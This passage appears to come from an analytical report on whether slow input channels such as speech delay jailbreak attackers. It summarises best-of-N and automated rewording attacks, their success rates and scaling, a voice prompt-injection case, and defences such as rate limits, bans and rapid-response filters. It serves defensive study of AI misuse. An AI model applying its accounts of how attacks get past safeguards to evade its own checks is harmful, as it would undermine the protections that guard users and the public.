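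The user answered honestly, and the reply carried only one bit of information. The attack still worked because the attacker had supplied the question and so decided what "yes" would mean. Limiting a reply to one bit is therefore safe only if the question is also safe. As with the certificates that listed several names, the attacker also exploited a difference in how two readers interpreted the same message. The user responded to what they heard, while the security check used the full text.

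Google's classifier has to recognize each new attack, and attackers have often evaded it. SafeBreach considers the design flawed because a single model handles both outside text and the system's own instructions. A more lasting solution might be to have ordinary program code write the permission question, based on the action about to be taken. The assistant would read only that question aloud, in the user's language, and the code would accept "yes" only as an answer to it. A stranger's message could then trigger the question but couldn't change its wording.

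## How much does a restricted channel slow an attacker down?

A restricted channel can add weeks to an attack if the attacker has to search for a working input through that channel, but only minutes if they already have one. The extra time protects the system only if someone notices the failed attempts and acts before the search succeeds.

### Finding an attack and delivering it

Suppose each attempt takes t seconds to enter, the attacker needs N attempts to find an input that works, and they then use it k times. If they do everything through the restricted channel, the total time is

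T = (N + k) · t

A slower channel increases t, which matters most when N is large. If the attacker searches elsewhere or copies a published attack, only k · t remains.

Many attacks are hard to find but easy to deliver. A computer had to train for a long time to discover the cyclic attack on KataGo, but people then learned to play it by hand, and one AudioHijack recording worked with many user requests. Other attacks need almost no search. In one, preparing a spoken story and grading the model's answer took about 12 seconds per request.

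### Thousands of random variations

A slow channel should hinder best-of-N attacks more than most, because they rely on many attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried 159 harmful requests on the leading models of the time. They changed each request at random, for example by scrambling letters in text, varying the lettering in a picture of the request, or altering the speed and background noise of a recorded human voice. A request counted as successful if any attempt produced relevant information, even if incomplete. People checked the replies that a grading program had flagged.

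| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Audio, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Realtime version for audio) | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | Doesn't accept audio |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

A single unaltered typed request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Audio was not reliably safer than text, since audio attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded about 10 percentage points more often than text attacks given the same number of attempts.

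After 100 text attempts, the success rate was already 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where 100 attempts cost about $9. A channel slow enough to limit an attacker to 100 attempts instead of 10,000 would have stopped slightly less than half of the successes on these two models.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law like the one for many-shot jailbreaking:

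−log(ASR) = a · N⁻ᵇ

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts nearly halves the left side. If that trend continued, a 90% success rate would take about 220,000 attempts.

An attacker's progress slows because the easy requests succeed first, leaving the hard ones. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives a scaling law by assuming that the chance of success per attempt varies in a particular way.

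*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the result is a clean power law. On five small open models, with up to 10,000 attempts, the exponent drifted as the number of attempts grew. Biroli's model predicts that failures eventually fall faster than any fixed power law, so a forecast from a short test could underestimate how often a patient attacker succeeds. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were off by only 4.6 percentage points on average, but they tended to be too low for the models that broke most often. Most of Biroli's experiments added noise inside the model, which an ordinary user can't do, though altering characters gave a similar pattern.

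Longer searches also produce more grading mistakes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that if a grader wrongly reports success for a fraction f of replies, the chance of at least one false report in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ. An error rate of 0.1% would produce at least one false success in 63% of searches lasting 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues' manual check should have removed most such errors.

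### Does a successful attempt work twice?

An attacker who finds a working input can't always rely on it. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful inputs again, they worked only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. At those rates, a known attack takes about three to seven attempts on average, which is still far fewer than thousands.

Unreliability matters more if the attacker gets only one chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts an attack as successful only if all k attempts work. An input with a 30% chance of working on each attempt would work three times in a row only 2.7% of the time.

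A restricted channel can also make each attempt less useful. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), best-of-N figures are meaningful only if the attempts differ. In Hughes and colleagues' tests with 500 text attempts, random variation made the attack 3.5 to 22 times as successful as repeating the same request. Transcription removes changes in pitch and background noise, and a spelling corrector would undo much of the letter scrambling. The attacker would then have to vary the wording, which takes more thought but often works better.

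### Do newer models take thousands of attempts?

Attacks that reword a request intelligently can break recent models in a few attempts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested programs that revise a request after each failure. One program achieved 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 in the first round, and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1. By the third round, there were few new successes. These figures are shares of the successes, so they don't show how often the models resisted. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 involved no revision.

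*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got past the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. Someone speaking 200 words per turn could finish five turns in under seven minutes.

Other attacks take much longer. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a program that sent thousands of prompts to one chatbot before the attack worked, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They also needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that took about 660,000 queries (roughly $330) to get past Anthropic's separate safety filter and 800,000 (roughly $210) to get past OpenAI's.

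A slow channel would make a search of that size impractical for one person. Speaking 660,000 requests of 200 words each would take 20 months without a break. Strong safeguards increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, and a slow channel increases the time each attempt takes, so the two reinforce each other. Slowing the channel achieves very little if the safeguards fail after three attempts.

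### An illustration: nine days or thirteen minutes

The table's figures are illustrative rather than measured. They assume that every attempt is a 200-word request and ignore the time the model takes to reply. Every column assumes one person working nonstop, except the last, which assumes 1,000 people making ten attempts each.

| How the words go in | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts by 1,000 people |
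|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking, 150 words a minute | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 13 minutes |
| Typing, 40 words a minute | 5 minutes | 8.3 hours | 35 days | 50 minutes |
| Slow entry, 10 words a minute | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 139 days | 3.3 hours |

Someone working eight hours a day would need three times as long. A much slower channel could make the search impractical for one person. With the P300 brain–computer speller, which takes 31.5 seconds per character, a single request would take over 10 hours and 10,000 requests would take about 12 years.

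The delay depends on the length of each request. A sample request in Hughes and colleagues' paper has 14 words, so a person could say it 10,000 times in about 16 hours. A method that needs fewer attempts can take longer overall if it makes each request longer. When Hughes and colleagues put 100 examples of misbehavior before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate fell from 6,000 to 274. If those examples averaged 50 words each, speaking them would take 33 minutes per attempt. The 274 attempts would then take more than six days, while 6,000 attempts at a 14-word request would take about nine hours.

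Best-of-N attacks are easy to divide among many people because no attempt depends on the result of another. A search in which each attempt builds on earlier failures is harder to divide, because people have to wait for one another's results. Finding enough people is possible, at least when there is a prize. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions a contest platform where more than 15,000 people have tried to break AI systems.

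An attacker with a copy of the model can bypass the channel and search for attacks at the speed of a computer. If a bank builds its telephone assistant on an openly downloadable model, anyone can get a copy. If the bank uses a closed model, an attacker may still reach it through its maker's typed interface. The bank's own instructions and filters might stop an attack developed there, but the telephone channel would not have slowed the search for it.

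Attackers may even be able to practice on a different model from the one they are targeting. CyberScoop reports that some jailbreaks found on small open models also worked directly on leading systems. Attackers can't count on this, since the prompt injections that Hofer and colleagues developed on small models did not transfer to GPT-5.

### Limits and bans

A limit on attempts protects a system more than a slow channel can alone. An attacker would have found the PIN within 36 hours on the smart lock that allowed unlimited spoken guesses, while Alexa's limit of three guesses left an attacker who guessed at random with a 0.03% chance of success. With a limit of 20 requests a day, 10,000 attempts from one account would take 500 days, however fast the attacker speaks.

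Companies also respond to suspicious requests. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists attempts to get around safety filters as a reason for a warning. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company handles high-risk requests from businesses that build on its models, currently in biology and chemistry. If a business repeatedly sends such requests, OpenAI returns an error and e-mails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the business's access.

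In seven days, one person working nonstop could speak about 7,500 of the 200-word requests but enter only about 500 at 10 words a minute. A slow channel therefore gives this kind of response more time to work. If the business gives each user a fixed identifier, OpenAI can act sooner against an individual by blocking that identifier after a clear violation. But OpenAI warns that blocking works only if the business also prevents the user from opening a new account. If the business blocks each account after ten attempts, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts needs 1,000 accounts, so the price of an account matters more than the speed of the channel.

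AISI's attack used several hundred thousand queries, run on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans. AISI says an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

Bans are common, but public figures don't show how quickly bans stop an attacker's search. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, for all kinds of policy violation. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million for the previous six months. The rise could reflect more fake accounts as much as better detection of jailbreaks.

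Bans also affect innocent users. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, after 398,000 appeals. The problem could be worse on a restricted channel, because a caller whose words the transcriber keeps getting wrong may repeat a request many times and look like an attacker.

### How long does a repair last?

Repairs have worked well against copied attacks but poorly against attackers who search for new ones. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested three versions of GPT-3.5 against jailbreaks shared online. Jailbreaks from the largest communities worked about as well in June 2023 as in March. On the November version, about 71% of all the jailbreaks tested had success rates below 10%, but three from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time. That version also refused simple arithmetic when the prompt included a blocked jailbreak, which suggests that it had learned to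 recognize the jailbreak's wording rather than the harmful request.

*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) compared handwritten jailbreaks with an automated attack on versions of ChatGPT from the same three months. The handwritten jailbreaks became less effective over time, while the automated attack, which writes new prompts for each version, kept succeeding more than 80% of the time. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested attacks every two weeks and found a similar difference. After one update to GPT-3.5, all but one of the attacks became less effective, and the steadier methods included several that search for new prompts each time.

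A company can now fix a weakness without waiting for a new model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, generated many similar ones, and trained a filter on them. The filter cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than 240-fold, and of new variants more than 15-fold. It raised refusals of ordinary requests only slightly.

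An attack may still be practical after a 15-fold cut in its success rate. If a variant's chance of success fell from 30% to 2% per attempt, the average number of attempts needed would rise from about 3 to 50. Speaking 50 attempts aloud would take just over an hour. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the company could recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards. They warn that attackers who know how the repair system works might learn to exploit it.

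Filters need regular updates. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of a 2023 collection of jailbreaks and ordinary requests. Nine months later, the share of jailbreaks it missed had risen from 0.2% to 5.5%. In a stricter setting that allowed one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary requests, weekly retraining cut the share missed from 4% to 0.3% without new human labels. These tests assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

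*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that fixes weaknesses every 24 hours. An attacker with a jailbreak that works on many requests might use it only a few times before the developer fixes it, because acting on the answers would take most of the day. The channel would not limit them, because a person could speak about 1,000 requests in 24 hours.

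Some fixes may not last or may not reach the system. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a security researcher's claim that a jailbreak of Claude worked again with the same prompts after Anthropic had marked it as resolved. Fixes can also take a long time to reach devices that run their own software. *Aftershock* (2026), which studied ordinary phone software, found that published Linux security fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach Android's monthly kernel versions. For the eight cases it followed to Google's Pixel phones, the median was 181 days. Nobody can force a fix onto an open model that an attacker has already downloaded.

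### Is delay worth having?

People who value delay argue that most security works by making attacks slower and harder. Many attackers give up when an attack takes too much time or skill. AISI's automated attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", which is time for society to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. On this view, a telephone line that lengthens the search for a working attack from an afternoon to a month is useful even if a determined attacker would eventually succeed.

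Critics reply that only the first attacker has to search for a working attack. Piet and colleagues drew some of their examples from a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked. Once an attack appears on such a site, anyone can copy it, so a restriction that looked strong in testing may fail while the company still believes it is protected. Willison (2026) quotes researchers who expect defense against prompt injection to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models can reliably identify who is speaking to them.

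An important part of this disagreement is how much harm one successful attack can do. Peng and colleagues consider rapid repair most useful when each failure does little damage or when an attacker needs a long series of answers. A restaurant can tolerate one absurd order and then fix its system, but if a single answer could cause serious harm, a repair the next day comes too late.

The other part is whether the company can repair the system before the attack spreads. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found a jailbreak for each that worked on many harmful requests about biology. An expert needed 10 minutes for one system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the other, which required a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak before the company fixed the weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes.
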